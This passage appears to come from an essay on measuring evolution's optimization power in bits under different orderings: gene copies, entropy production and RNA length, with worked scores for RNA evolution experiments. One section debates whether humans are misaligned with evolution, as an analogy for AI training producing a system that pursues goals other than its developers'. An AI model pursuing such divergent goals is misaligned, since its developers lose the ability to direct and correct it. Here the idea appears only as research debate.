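where Δs is the total entropy produced in making one copy, in units of k. Faster growth and greater durability both raise the minimum. England's 2012 preprint estimates that a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the real reaction releases about 10. DNA is so much more durable that it would have to release 16, which the same reaction can't supply.

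According to MIT News, England found that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off at most about six times the minimum heat required to copy itself (the preprint had put it below three). He was impressed by how little heat the bacterium wastes, which makes it harder to cite his work as evidence that evolution maximizes dissipation. Ranking bacteria by heat per copy would put a wasteful one above an efficient one.

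Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the underlying relation by a different method. According to him, it implies that a replicator that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster". The relation limits how fast a replicator can grow for a given amount of dissipation, but it doesn't imply that the replicator will grow that fast. For example, a bacterium that gave off extra heat without any benefit would have a higher limit but grow no faster.

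Even the limit that dissipation is said to place on growth is disputed. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* argues that no universal relation can connect dissipation with growth and decay rates. One reason is that England's starting rule compares copying with its exact reverse, while most things decay in other ways. The RNA molecule forms by a reaction that releases a small fragment called pyrophosphate, but it falls apart by reacting with water, so its lifetime doesn't show how often copying runs backwards.

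In 2015 England extended his approach to matter continually driven by an outside force, such as particles in an oscillating field. Some arrangements of the particles absorb more energy from the force than others and release it as heat. This heat loss makes the reverse change unlikely, so those arrangements can be hard to leave. The matter may then look adapted to the force, an effect he called dissipative adaptation. But which arrangement forms also depends on its energy and on how easily the particles can reach it, so the theory doesn't predict maximum dissipation in general.

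England's preprint is also relevant to the choice of an ordering. He imagines showing a microbiologist every possible arrangement of the atoms in a flask and asking how many healthy *E. coli* each one contains. Physicists can use the answers in calculations but can't derive them from physics, because what counts as a copy depends on how an observer classifies the arrangements.

### Tyler's case for entropy production

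Tim Tyler used several of these ideas to argue that evolution maximizes entropy production, not DNA survival, as Dawkins had said. Every genome comes with a metabolism, so whatever multiplies genes also multiplies bodies that use up energy. Trees grow tall to reach the sunlight first and degrade it, and people in France are building a fusion reactor that will let them use up energy even faster. Tyler takes the physical basis for the principle of maximum entropy production from Dewar and credits the principle itself to Lotka, though Lotka wrote about energy flow.

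He thinks flames and growing crystals are primitive relatives of living things. All of them spread and use up sources of order, but living things also pass on large amounts of complex information and can store food for future shortages. In his view, genetics is how organisms keep themselves going so that they can produce more entropy.

Tyler uses the expected utility theorem to choose between DNA survival and entropy production as the quantity evolution maximizes. He says that when a system seems to maximize two quantities, the theorem lets us look for a single quantity that it truly maximizes. He picks entropy production because it explains roughly what DNA survival explains "and a whole lot more besides".

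The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't support this. It shows that a utility function can summarize an agent's preferences between gambles if those preferences are consistent enough. Natural selection doesn't choose between gambles, so it has no preferences to summarize.

Even if evolution did make such choices, the theorem would give no reason to prefer the more general quantity. Where gene copies and entropy production rose together, choices between guaranteed outcomes would fit both. Only cases where they didn't rise together could show which one mattered, or whether some mixture did. One such case is microbes that experimenters have selected for how much they grow on a given amount of food rather than how fast they use it. Another is the cactus, which keeps its pores closed during the day to save water and so dissipates less.

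Even if Tyler dropped the theorem and relied on generality alone, entropy production probably would not explain the same things as gene copies. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio and the spread of driving genes both depend on which genes leave more copies, and neither follows from a tendency to produce heat. If generality decided the matter, the principle of least action, which Tyler lists as a rival, would also have a strong claim, because it covers a great deal of physics, including systems that produce no entropy.

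### Final entropy and the rate of producing it

"Evolution maximizes entropy" can mean ranking outcomes by how much total entropy they end with, or by how fast they produce it. Evolution's measured optimization power depends on which ranking is used.

Schneider and Kay illustrate entropy with 10,000 marbles in a box with ten compartments. If all the marbles start in one compartment and someone shakes the box, each compartment ends up with about 1,000, because far more arrangements are nearly even than crowded. If evenly spread arrangements rank higher, random shaking alone reaches the high ranks, and a typical result scores only about one bit of optimization power. If crowded arrangements rank higher instead, finding all the marbles in a single compartment would score about 33,000 bits.

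When one measures entropy also matters. Suppose a store of fuel has a 50% chance of burning up by itself every 1,000 years until it is gone. Microbes arrive and use it all up within a year. The table ranks outcomes by how much entropy the fuel has produced by a deadline, so an outcome where the fuel is gone ranks above one where it remains.

| Deadline | Chance the fuel would be gone without microbes | Score |
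|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07% | 10.5 bits |
| 100 years | 6.7% | 3.9 bits |
| 1,000 years | 50% | 1 bit |
| 10,000 years | 99.9% | 0.001 bits |

The microbes do the same thing in every row. A short deadline in effect ranks outcomes by rate, while a long one ranks them by final entropy. With a long deadline, the microbes get almost no credit for the final state, because the second law would have brought it about anyway.

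Ranking outcomes by dissipation rate doesn't guarantee a high score either. If Dewar is right that lifeless systems also settle into the state that produces entropy fastest, a lifeless planet already produces entropy about as fast as its constraints allow. Life could score well only by loosening those constraints. The principle also covers non-living systems, which Tyler counts as a strength, but this is a weakness for measuring optimization power because whatever happens without optimization belongs in the baseline.

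Yudkowsky connects optimization with *lower* entropy in the variables that an optimizer cares about. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he imagines a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and nobody knows its current setting. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of entropy from it. The second law requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Total entropy hasn't fallen, but the optimizer cares about the switch and not about the photon. He argues that without this difference in what the optimizer cares about, the second law would make optimization impossible.

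England's figures for *E. coli* show the same exchange. In the 2012 preprint, he assumes that an amino acid starts with about 100 cubic nanometres of broth to move around in, and has a hundred-thousandth of that space once it is part of a protein. This removes 16.6 bits of entropy for each of about 1.6 billion amino acids. If we rank outcomes by how many amino acids are in their places, and use random scattering as the baseline, one new bacterium scores about 27 billion bits. For each amino acid, the cell also gives off heat worth about 317 bits of entropy, roughly 19 times the entropy it removed. If we rank outcomes by heat instead, we count those 317 bits as the achievement and treat the protein as a by-product.

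### Earth with and without life

Plants dissipate much more energy by evaporating water than by growing. Schneider and Kay report that a plant gives off 200 to 500 grams of water for each gram of material it makes by photosynthesis, and that each gram of water takes about 600 calories to evaporate. Evaporation therefore uses 120 to 300 kilocalories per gram of material made, compared with about 4 stored in a gram of sugar.

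They also describe a climate model that researchers ran twice for the same place, once with rainforest and once with grassland. The rainforest absorbed 204 watts per square metre and put 63% of it into evaporation, while the grassland absorbed 186 and put in 48%. Vegetation clearly affects how energy leaves the ground, but both runs included plants, so they don't compare land with and without life. Real deserts are a poor substitute for a model run without life because they also have very little water to evaporate. Evaporation carried away only 2% of the energy that the Sahara absorbed, against 70% in the Amazon.

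Life may make little difference to Earth's total entropy production. Earth radiates about as much energy as it absorbs, with or without organisms, and most of its entropy production comes from turning sunlight into much cooler radiation. Life can change the total mainly by changing how much sunlight Earth reflects, which is now about 30%. By a rough calculation, entropy production would be about 5% lower if Earth reflected 35% and about 5% higher if it reflected 25%. It is unclear whether a lifeless Earth would reflect more or less sunlight, because forests darken the land but some plankton release gases that help form clouds, which reflect sunlight.

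Tyler says that life makes Earth act more like a black body, a perfect absorber and emitter, than the Moon does. But the Moon reflects only about 12% of sunlight, so it absorbs more energy per square metre than Earth. It radiates most of this energy from its hot day side, and radiating at a higher temperature produces less entropy for the same energy. If we treat Earth as having a single temperature and assume that each patch of the Moon radiates energy as fast as it arrives, Earth produces entropy at about 1.19 watts per kelvin per square metre and the Moon at about 1.13. The Moon, which has no life, no oceans and almost no air, therefore produces entropy at about 95% of Earth's rate.

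Suppose that lifeless versions of Earth would reflect anything from 20% to 40% of sunlight, with every value equally likely. The real Earth, at 30%, would then score 1 bit by total entropy production, close to what chance would give. Lotka's ranking, by the energy that flows through living things, gives the real Earth an infinite score, because every lifeless Earth has a flow of zero and so has no chance of matching it. A finite score would require a baseline that includes life but leaves out selection.

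## The view that evolution has no ordering of its own

Relativists think evolution has a definite amount of optimization power under each ordering and none without one, much as a train has one speed relative to the ground and another relative to a passing car. They disagree with people who say that evolution optimizes gene copies, inclusive fitness, complexity or dissipation, all of whom assume that there is a right answer. Sceptics go further and say that natural selection is a mechanism with many effects, and that calling one of them its goal adds nothing.

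A relativist and a sceptic can agree on every fact about living things and every score the formula produces, but they disagree about whether evolution is worth calling an optimizer.

### Optimization relative to an ordering

Under Altair's definition, which is relativist in form, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering over time, and no utility function is needed. His *Draft* treats the ordering as an "input parameter", which whoever applies the definition must supply. He thinks it would be unfair to rule some criteria out by definition, because one can imagine a process that improves the world by any given criterion. When a reader suspected that a solar flare would count as optimization, Altair accepted that it probably would.

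Continental drift would count as optimization too. The Atlantic widens by a few centimetres a year, so the continents are moving up the ordering if we rank states of the Earth by the width of the Atlantic, and down it if we rank them by the width of the Pacific, which is shrinking. This doesn't require continents to want anything. In a system like this, *Order-theoretic optimization* says, there may be "no one" to say what is better or worse. On this view, the same is true of evolution. It multiplies some gene variants, makes some lineages more complex and gives off heat, and each of these is movement up some ordering.

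A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the same problem about the person in Yudkowsky's example who saves the world by forcing a switch and gives off a photon of waste heat. The reader asked whether another mind might notice only the photon and conclude that a "photon maximiser" had hit the switch by accident. The formula allows this. Suppose that without interference the switch would be in the right position half the time, and a photon would leave a quarter of the time. The event then scores 1 bit if outcomes are ranked by whether the world survives, and 2 bits if they are ranked by photons. Tyler, who thinks evolution maximizes entropy production, sees living things somewhat as this observer sees the rescue, treating what looks like a by-product as the thing being optimized.

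Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument for relativity in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. By their definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. For example, someone studying a person using a stick has to decide whether the stick is part of the agent. A reference frame is a full set of such choices.

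The condition about goals matters most for evolution. Abel and colleagues point out that any system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer goals from behaviour, showing that any behaviour is consistent with a system that values every outcome equally. All outcomes tie under that ordering, so evolution scores 0 bits of optimization power whatever happens.

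Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer needs a further principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. The need for a principle seems right, but it doesn't follow that all principles are equally good. They acknowledge that it is unclear which ones are defensible. Their argument is also informal, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no proof. They don't apply it to evolution.

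The comparison with speed is inexact. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. The train's speed is enough to convert any passenger's speed between the two frames, but converting a gene-copy score into a complexity score requires the whole complexity ranking. Observers in different frames also agree about some things, such as how fast two trains are approaching each other, while different orderings can give different answers even about which of two populations is more optimized. For a given outcome, the orderings share only the maximum score that the baseline allows.

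Still, a relative quantity needn't be a matter of opinion. Once the ordering and the baseline are fixed, so is the score. Two people who both use drift as the baseline and rank outcomes by the variant's share must get the same score, whatever they think of the variant. This addresses a reader's complaint, in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, that optimization power seems to belong to our map of the world, whereas length belongs to the territory.

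Altair is only partly a relativist, since he writes that in virtually all practical cases a system is "more or less objectively" optimizing for some criterion. He also thinks there is a solution to the problem of after-the-fact orderings, which put whatever happened at the top.

### Selection as a mechanism with effects

Sceptics point out that biologists can describe natural selection completely in terms of variation, inheritance and reproduction, without mentioning a goal. Adding that the goal is to maximize gene copies doesn't identify another cause.

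The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), distinguishes two ways biologists talk about goals. They may treat an organism as an agent, as when they say a bird is trying to raise as many young as it can, or they may treat natural selection as the agent, a Mother Nature who picks the variants she likes. Okasha defends the first way of talking where an organism's traits all serve one overall purpose, but he is much more doubtful about treating selection as an agent. A bird's wings, eyes and nesting habits may all contribute to its reproduction, so the word "goal" has something to refer to, whereas selection has no such set of parts working together.

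Another philosopher of biology, Elliott Sober, described a toy that shows how selection can work without a goal. Balls drop through a series of shelves with smaller and smaller holes, so that only the smallest balls reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green. Sober says there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because a ball's size causes it to get through. The toy has no goal of collecting either small balls or green ones.

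Attempts to name what evolution optimizes have also run into problems. In one online discussion of the question, the questioner didn't see why evolution should count as an optimization process when continental drift doesn't. Another participant suggested starting with a thermostat, which optimizes without getting better at its job, and added that each species has its own evolution, since what helps foxes harms rabbits. Asked what fox evolution keeps steady, this participant answered "inclusive reproductive fitness". The questioner took the population's average inclusive fitness to be its growth rate, which selection doesn't always raise.

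That step does not account for Hamilton's definition, under which average inclusive fitness can rise while the population does worse. But the example given with it is good. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better than the old kind and needs 10% more food. Its better hunting more than covers the extra food it needs, so it replaces the old kind. If the prey can supply 1,100 units of food a day and an old wolf needs 10, the land supports 110 wolves. New wolves need 11 units each, so the land supports only 100 of them, or fewer if better hunting depletes the prey. Selection has moved the population up if we order populations by the new variant's share, and down if we order them by number of wolves.

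Even "evolution maximizes fitness" has several meanings. *Efficiency and Responsiveness in Evolution Model* (2016) lists four that biologists use. Two are that selection raises a population's mean fitness and that mean fitness is highest when gene frequencies are stable. The other two are that selection spreads traits that maximize an individual's fitness and that all organisms have such traits once gene frequencies are stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, both claims about mean fitness are false, but both claims about individuals are true as long as each individual takes the others' behaviour as given.

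In *Is optimization a good metaphor of evolution?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a similar complaint about his own field. He objects to the popular argument that the brain must be optimal because evolution produced it, and that understanding the brain therefore means finding out what it optimizes. He says this leaves the criterion unspecified, and that evolution depends on history in a way that a search for the best overall design doesn't. His example is mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its usable energy, which descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell and still have small genomes of their own. Dependence on history is a reason not to expect the best possible design, but it doesn't show that there is no ordering, because a process can move up an ordering and get stuck before it reaches the top.

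### Orderings that predict

Relativists and sceptics both have to explain why some orderings make good predictions and others don't. Wanting to save the world and maximising photons explain the original flip of the switch equally well, but they predict different behaviour afterwards. If the switch is already in the right position, someone who wants to save the world will leave it alone, but a photon maximiser should keep flipping it to produce more waste heat. Similarly, if someone repaints the balls in Sober's toy, it still lets the small ones through, whatever their colour.

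Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio is a good example from evolution. If males become scarce, an observer who thinks about gene copies will expect males to become common again. An observer who thinks evolution minimizes waste will expect males to stay scarce, since a few can father all the young.

Abel and colleagues leave room for this reply. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful, and they suggest turning it into a rule that chooses frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If such a rule works, optimization can be relative to a frame without the choice of frame being arbitrary. An ordering by the width of the Atlantic would still be available, but we would have a reason not to use it for biology.

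A sceptic can answer that the mechanism alone accounts for these predictions. Someone who knew every organism's genes and circumstances could indeed work out the next generation without any ordering, but nobody has that knowledge. Fisher's argument is valuable because it works without identifying a single gene. An ordering can be a good summary of a mechanism even if the mechanism has no goal.

This reply to relativists doesn't establish a single best ordering, though, because which ordering predicts best depends on what one wants to predict. Counting copies of a driving gene explains why it spreads through a population of mice even though it harms their young, while inclusive fitness is more useful for predicting whether a bird will feed its sister's chicks. One could try to make the comparison exact by measuring how well each ordering compresses the evidence.

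### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

The choice of ordering affects an argument about AI. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. If selecting for reproduction can produce minds that care about other things, training an AI system to do what its developers want might produce a system that pursues other goals. AI researchers call this misalignment. Human evolution is their only example of a process that created general intelligence.

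The AI researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), makes two separate claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people don't literally maximize their inclusive genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. The second, which he accepts is more debatable, is that the future wouldn't be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness.

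In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the analogy. He ranks outcomes by the number of copies of human genes. There are more than eight billion people, over 10,000 times as many as he would expect for a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence often turned a species against its own reproduction, we should find traces of earlier intelligent species that suddenly died out. This argument is weaker, because we would also find no traces if intelligent species hardly ever evolved.

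Cannell's number is impressive because it is based on amounts. The formula for optimization power uses only ranks, and it gives a more modest result. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans. If the baseline is a random draw from the eight and a larger population counts as better, humans rank first and score 3 bits. Because the size of the lead doesn't affect the score, they would still score 3 bits if they outnumbered chimpanzees by one.

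Cannell debated the question with the writer TekhneMakre in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre's test is whether people make their genes as common as they could in the next generation. Most people obviously don't. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise more children avoid having them. TekhneMakre is also revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of themself, and thinks others would be too.

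Under this ordering, the scores are much lower. Suppose a couple could raise any number of children from none to eight, each equally likely under the baseline, and chooses two. Seven of the nine possible outcomes are at least as good for their genes, so the couple scores 0.36 bits, while a random choice would score 1.12 bits on average. This ignores any help they give to relatives, which inclusive fitness would count.

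Cannell replies that individual failures are irrelevant. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection works by trying many variants and discarding most of them. He says it makes no difference to evolution whether someone died young or chose not to have children, but TekhneMakre considers the distinction crucial because the choice shows what the person was trying to do.

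They also disagree about which process humans should be compared with. TekhneMakre distinguishes evolution in general, in which whatever copies itself well becomes common, from the evolution of the human lineage, which accounts for nearly all of humans' design. Cannell replies that it doesn't matter that most of the selection for brains took place within the species, just as corporations mostly optimize for profit even if most of their innovation comes from competition inside them.

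The analogy isn't very convincing. A company's owners can reward a department for raising the whole company's profits, but selection within a species has no owner to do this. Selection changes only each gene variant's share, and if farming allows everyone to raise twice as many children, the population grows but no share changes. An ordering based on shares therefore ranks all population sizes equally, and the growth to eight billion people counts as neither a success nor a failure.

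Cannell and TekhneMakre agree on most of the facts, including that there are a great many humans and that most individuals don't maximize their genetic fitness. Their remaining factual disagreements are fairly narrow. Cannell thinks some people are strongly devoted to spreading their genes, and mentions men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, sometimes committing serious crimes. TekhneMakre agrees that these men are examples but says there are very few such people, a disagreement that more counting could settle.

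The bigger factual question is what people will do as they become more powerful. TekhneMakre argues that technology has increased the number of gene copies only as a side effect of people seeking power for other reasons, and that the number will fall once people can get what they want without making more copies. Cannell refuses to count this predicted fall because it hasn't happened, and he thinks calling the increase temporary assumes the conclusion. TekhneMakre replies that what people say they want today is already evidence for the prediction.

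Under Altair's definition, how optimized a state is doesn't depend on what it will lead to, so today's population ranks high by number of copies even if a collapse is coming. Someone who cares about the collapse should rank whole histories instead. But if people ever replace their bodies with computers and human DNA disappears, Cannell's own ordering will put that state at the bottom.

Evidence about people cannot settle whether to rank outcomes by the number of gene copies, by their share, or by how well individuals use their opportunities. Whether people are *trying* to spread their genes is a separate, factual question about human motives, and someone could answer it without deciding what evolution optimizes.

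TekhneMakre came to a similar view during the debate and stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution. TekhneMakre now said that evolution pushes the world into a small set of outcomes, but that a program searching for faster chip designs does too, and the program does not rank long-run futures from better to worse. Cannell still maintained that evolution has a utility function, which is the direction in which it changes the population, and that this direction is toward fitness in the current environment.

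TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for what happened to humans, where a process selected strongly for one thing and produced an agent that pursues another. This version of the argument works even if evolution has no ordering of its own. It still needs a fact about what selection favoured, but Sober's distinction can supply one, since hunger and sexual desire spread *because* they led to more surviving offspring. This version is also closer to the situation of AI developers, who have preferences of their own but have to train a system by some narrower test. Humans show that such a process can produce an agent with other goals, but a single case is weak evidence of how often it will.

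## One RNA evolution experiment scored under each ordering

Nobody can rerun human evolution or find out what our ancestors would have become without selection. RNA evolution in a test tube is easier to score, because experimenters know what they started with and can freeze samples along the way. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, copied a virus's RNA outside any living cell and tracked its length, its copying speed and its ability to infect bacteria. Each of these three measures can serve as an ordering for scoring the same result.

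### The experiment

The virus, Qβ, infects bacteria and carries its genes on a single strand of RNA, which an enzyme called a replicase copies. The virus normally needs genes for its coat and for part of the replicase, but Mills and colleagues supplied purified replicase and the nucleotides that RNA is made of. The RNA therefore did not need its genes, only whatever sequences the replicase needs to recognize and copy it.

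They put 0.2 micrograms of viral RNA into a quarter of a millilitre of this mixture and let it copy for 20 minutes. Then they moved 0.02 millilitres, or 8% of the liquid, into a fresh tube, and repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. From the 14th transfer on, they shortened the copying time in stages to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that were finished first. The copying took less than 14 hours in total.

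The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, the experimenters could find no newly made RNA of the original size. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. Synthesis reached full speed in 1.5 minutes, compared with 6 for the original, and the replicase then built RNA 2.6 times as fast. Mills and colleagues calculated from this rate and the shorter length that new molecules appeared 15 times as fast.

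The 83% and the 15 both depend on the length of the original RNA, which nobody knew exactly at the time. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put the shortened RNA at 550 nucleotides and the original at 3,600. *Viruses and Evolution*, a 2019 review, gives the original as 4,217. If 550 is right, the RNA lost about 87% of its length and multiplied about 20 times as fast. The same review says, as popular accounts often do, that the 74 transfers produced an RNA of 218 nucleotides, but that is the length of a different RNA that Spiegelman's laboratory sequenced in 1973.

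### Choosing the outcomes and the baseline

An outcome here is the sequence of one RNA molecule picked at random from the final tube. The possible outcomes are all RNA sequences up to the starting length.

The simplest baseline makes all sequences of a given length equally likely. RNA has four kinds of nucleotide, so each sequence of length L has a probability of 1 in 4ᴸ, which limits its score to 2L bits. The limit is 1,100 bits for the 550-nucleotide RNA and 436 bits for the 218-nucleotide one. The 1967 RNA scores below its limit when sequences are ranked by copying speed, because a later variant copied faster. Levisohn and Spiegelman's variant needed less than 1/300 as much starting material to make a measurable amount of RNA in 15 minutes, which works out to about eight extra doublings.

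This baseline gives silly results when it covers sequences of different lengths. Three quarters of all sequences up to 3,600 nucleotides long have exactly 3,600, because there are far more possible long sequences than short ones. If shorter RNA ranks higher, the 1967 RNA scores about 6,100 bits for its length alone. A single nucleotide would score about 7,198 bits, although it isn't an RNA strand and can't be copied.

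A better baseline is copying with mutation but no differences in copying rate. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use such a baseline, a population that mutates and drifts without selection, and measure how far selection moves the probabilities away from it. Their measure, like the one Adami and colleagues used, counts 2 bits for each nucleotide that selection specifies exactly. It requires no ordering, because it measures how much selection changed the probabilities, not whether the change was an improvement. Estimating it for the RNA experiment would take many repeat runs, to see which nucleotides come out the same each time.

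Under this baseline, molecules still differ in how fast the replicase can copy them, and an experimenter could measure those differences afterwards. The only assumption is that these differences did not affect which molecules became common.

We can use the transfers to estimate roughly what copying would have produced without selection. Each tube received 8% of the previous tube's RNA, so the RNA had to multiply about 12.5-fold each time to return to its previous amount. Over 74 transfers that is about 270 doublings, and a typical molecule at the end would have just under 200 copyings in its ancestry. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) gives the replicase's error rate as about one per 100,000 nucleotides. At that rate the typical molecule would carry around seven single-nucleotide mutations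 but would otherwise look much like the original. It is harder to estimate how many molecules would also have lost large pieces, because Mills and colleagues didn't measure how often the replicase skips a stretch of RNA.

### The scores

The table's middle column gives results from the 1967 experiment. The scores in the last column are rough estimates with unselected copying as the baseline, except the zero for infection, which holds under any baseline.

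| What ranks higher | Result after 74 transfers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of the winning variant | Replaced the full-length RNA | At least 36 bits |
| Faster copying | 15 times as many new molecules | Unknown |
| More nucleotides used per hour | 2.6 times as many | Unknown |
| Shorter RNA | 17% of the original length | 2.5 to 22 bits, depending on how common deletions are |
| Longer RNA | 17% of the original length | 0.3 bits or less |
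| Better at infecting bacteria | Not infectious | 0 bits |

**Copies.** A sequence alone has no copy number, so the outcome for this row has to be the contents of the whole tube. The starting 0.2 micrograms contained about 100 billion molecules. If the winning variant began as one of them, its chance of ever taking over by drift was 1 in 100 billion, which gives a minimum score of 36.5 bits. The true score would be far higher, because 74 transfers is almost no time for a variant to spread through so many molecules by drift. But if the same deletion happened separately in a thousand molecules, the minimum would fall by 10 bits.

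**Copying rate** is the natural measure of fitness here, and using it hardly differs from counting gene copies. Each molecule is both the gene and the organism, so no gene can spread at its carrier's expense. The experimenters supplied the replicase, so no molecule can help another by making replicase. Inclusive fitness is therefore just how fast a molecule is copied.

The improvement in copying rate is the experiment's most impressive result, but it can't be converted into bits. That would require knowing what fraction of unselected molecules would copy at least as fast as the final RNA, and Mills and colleagues compared the final RNA with the original. The fraction is probably small, because they point out that random fragments of the viral RNA can't complete the copying process, so being short isn't enough.

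An experimenter could collect the missing data by starting every new tube with one molecule picked at random, which would remove most of the selection while letting mutations build up. Levisohn and Spiegelman report that a single molecule is enough to start a reaction. The experimenter could run a few thousand separate lines this way and measure how fast each line's RNA copies. If only 1 line in 1,000 matched the 1967 RNA's speed, the 1967 RNA would score about 10 bits. Confirming a score of 30 bits would be impractical because it would take about a billion lines.

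**Nucleotides used.** The replicase releases energy each time it adds a nucleotide, so nucleotides used per hour can stand in for dissipation, although this leaves out heat from other reactions in the tube. The score is unknown for the same reason as the copying-rate score, but the two measures can rank RNAs differently. For example, an RNA half as long as the original that multiplied six times as fast would use nucleotides three times as fast. It would rank above the 1967 RNA by nucleotide use but well below it by copying rate.

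Selection in the tubes favored faster copying in such cases, because the transfers carried molecules forward regardless of how much material had gone into making them. Nucleotide use still rose in this experiment, but by much less than the number of molecules.

**Length.** If shorter RNA ranks higher, the score depends on how often a copying error produces a molecule that is as short as the final RNA and can still be copied. If this happens once in 1,000 copyings, about 18% of unselected molecules would be that short by the end, and the final RNA scores about 2.5 bits. The score rises to about 12 bits if the rate is one in a million and about 22 bits if it is one in a billion. If longer RNA ranks higher, nearly every unselected molecule is at least as long as the final RNA, so the score is close to zero at any of these rates.

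In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* fast copying and selection *of* short molecules, so a high score for shortness doesn't mean that selection favoured short RNA for its own sake. Levisohn and Spiegelman found very little change in length among the variants they selected later, even though some copied faster than others.

**Infection.** An RNA that can't infect bacteria ties for last place, so it scores 0 bits. Ranking RNAs by how many of the genes needed for infection they keep would give the same result. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, a 2016 review, reports that the final RNA had lost all three genes that the original encoded.

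Mutation alone wouldn't have eliminated the infectious RNA so quickly. By the fourth transfer, a typical molecule was only about ten rounds of copying removed from the starting RNA. At the error rate given above, about two thirds of molecules would still have had no single-nucleotide mutations without selection. The infectious RNA disappeared because faster-copying molecules crowded it out. Its disappearance is the clearest sign of selection in the early tubes, but it gets the lowest possible score when infectious RNA ranks highest.

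### When the RNA has to make its own replicase

The replicase gene was useless in the 1967 tubes because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. The biologist Norikazu Ichihashi and his colleagues built a system in which the RNA has to encode the enzyme. Their starting RNA is about 2,040 nucleotides long and carries the gene for the main part of the same Qβ replicase. Tiny water droplets in oil hold the RNA, with *E. coli* machinery that translates it into protein. In each round, the experimenters incubated the droplets for five hours, replaced 80% of them with fresh ones, and stirred the mixture so that droplets merged and split.

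Within two rounds, parasites appeared: RNAs of about 220 nucleotides that had lost the replicase gene and relied on replicase encoded by other RNAs, called hosts. They replicated much faster than the hosts because they were shorter. Without separate droplets, such parasites could overrun the population, but a droplet that contains only parasites has no replicase, so nothing in it gets copied.

The hosts then evolved resistance. Furubayashi and colleagues tested this by mixing equal amounts of one host and one parasite. The original host less than doubled, while an early parasite multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold against the same parasite. New parasites, about 500 and 1,000 nucleotides long, appeared in the later rounds.

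Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi continued the experiment to round 240 (*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, 2022). By then the descendants of the single starting RNA included three lineages of hosts and two of parasites. Their numbers swung wildly for most of the experiment, but all five persisted together over the last 50 or so rounds. One host lineage made a replicase that copied all five kinds of RNA. One parasite depended on that host alone, while the other could use the replicase of any of the three hosts.

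To check that these relationships kept the lineages going, Mizuuchi and colleagues restarted the experiment with only five RNAs, one common one from each lineage. Four of them kept replicating together for at least 22 rounds. The fifth, a host, soon died out, perhaps because it needed another RNA that the experimenters hadn't isolated. In simulations, removing any one of the four tended to drive at least one of the others extinct. Two further runs, branched from the main one at about round 75, also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, though with different mutations.

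*Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, a 2022 study that combined simulations with experiments, suggests why parasites might help a network grow. One or two hosts with a parasite could persist under a wider range of conditions than the other combinations of two or three RNAs tested.

### Which verdicts reverse

Ranking RNAs by whether they have a working replicase gene gives opposite results in the two experiments. The 1967 RNA lost the gene and scores 0 bits. In the droplets, hosts kept it for 240 rounds, or nearly 400 copyings for a typical molecule. At the same error rate as before, an unselected RNA would have picked up about eight mutations. If a third of such mutations disable the gene (a guess), only about 7% of unselected RNAs would still have a working copy, so a host with a working copy scores just under 4 bits. Large deletions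 would make working genes rarer among unselected RNAs and raise the score.

That score applies only to working hosts. A parasite from the same droplets scores 0, and so do many hosts. In an earlier experiment, the group found that random mutations had left about 60% of a host population unable to make a working replicase.

The baseline is also harder to define for the droplets. In the 1967 experiment, one can imagine the supplied replicase copying every molecule at the same rate. In the droplets, an RNA gets copied only if something nearby makes the enzyme, so a population whose genes had mostly broken would stop copying. The 4-bit estimate assumes that copying continues anyway.

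Counting the kinds of RNA that live off one another gives a similar reversal. The 1967 experiment started and ended with one kind, although two sizes coexisted for part of the time, so it ends at the bottom of this ranking and scores 0 bits. The droplets went from one kind to five. This result must score above zero if copying without selection would sometimes leave fewer than five, but nobody has measured how often it would. The two extra runs don't help, because they show what selection tends to produce, not what would happen without it.

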